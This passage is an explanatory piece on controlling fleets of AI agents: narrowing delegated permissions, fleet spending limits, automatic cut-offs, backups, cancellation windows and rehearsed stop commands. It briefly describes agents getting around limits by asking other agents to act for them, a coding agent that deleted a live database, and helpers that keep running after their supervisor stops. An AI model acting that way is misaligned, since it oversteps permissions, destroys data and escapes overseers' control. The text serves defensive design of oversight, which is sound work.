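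An agent in a group may get around its limits by asking another agent to act for it. A reporting agent without permission to delete records might ask an administrative agent to "clear the old entries", and the administrative agent might treat this as a legitimate request. Security engineers call the misled agent a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues recommend that permissions narrow each time an agent delegates a task, and that software check them again at every sensitive action. If a person withdraws a permission halfway through a long job, the change has to interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of the job would miss it.

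Narrow permissions also make agents less useful. Staff who tire of access requests may grant far more access than the job needs. Traditional company-wide risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many such systems never get beyond experiments, and those that do are often allowed only a narrow set of actions. Reid and colleagues consider alternatives, such as approving an agent's plans one at a time or extending its duties gradually, as with an apprentice. They treat this as an open problem, partly because a company can't hold an agent accountable as it could an employee.

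Spending limits need to cover the fleet as well as each agent. A daily limit of $50 for each of 1,000 agents allows the fleet to spend $50,000. If every agent can start ten helpers with the same allowance, the total rises to $550,000. A shared limit caps the total, but without individual limits, one runaway agent could use up the whole budget. The deployer also has to decide what happens to a job that reaches its limit before it finishes, since a partial data transfer may do more harm than no transfer.

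An automatic cut-off stops an activity when a measurement leaves its normal range. At Knight Capital, a rule that stopped the router once it had sent orders for more shares than customers wanted would probably have prevented most of the loss. But cut-offs can also trip when nothing is wrong, and a faulty measurement could shut down a healthy fleet. During Amazon's outage, an automatic response to failed tests kept removing working equipment. One remedy is to require a person's approval before a cut-off removes more than a tenth of the fleet. This is sensible for servers but could be too slow for weapons firing at their own side.

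### Backups and a rehearsed stop

Backups protect against agents that damage data, whatever the reason. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database. The agents must not have permission to change the backup, or the same mistake could destroy both copies. Staff also need to practise restoring it, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Restoring one part of a system can cause new errors if the other parts have changed since the backup, as Knight's staff found when they brought back old code.

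For actions that a backup can't undo, such as sending an email or a payment, a deployer can add a cancellation window, in which the system holds the action for perhaps ten minutes before carrying it out. This delays every correct action by the same amount, and it helps only if a person or an automated check reviews the held actions before the window closes.

Finally, the deployer needs a command that stops the whole fleet. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent also stop any helpers it has started, and that each agent have a maximum lifetime in case the command doesn't reach it. Otherwise, helpers can keep running after the agent that supervised them has stopped. Ordinary background programs can keep running too, like the two scripts Ash started and left running.

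A stronger version gives every agent permission to act for only ten minutes at a time. The deployer stops the fleet by refusing to renew the permissions. This works even on agents that never receive the stop message, as long as other systems enforce the expiry. But if the renewal service fails, every agent stops within ten minutes, which is a common-cause failure similar to the expired leases that prolonged Amazon's outage. A longer permission period makes accidental stops less likely, but it also means deliberate stops take longer.

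The stop command needs a rehearsal with the full fleet, in conditions where a mistake can do little damage. Stopping can be harmful in itself, as the robotaxis in Wuhan showed. Engineers should record:

- how long the last agent takes to stop;
- which programs and helpers keep running;
- where vehicles come to rest and what they block;
- which jobs remain half finished;
- how long the fleet takes to restart safely.

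The rehearsal may show that one stop command isn't enough. A warehouse might need one command that halts the carts immediately when a person is lying in an aisle, and another that moves them away from the exits before stopping them in a fire. A frightened supervisor could press the wrong one, so staff have to practise choosing between them. They also need to practise the restart, because 1,000 agents resuming work in the same second could overload the service whose failure made the stop necessary.
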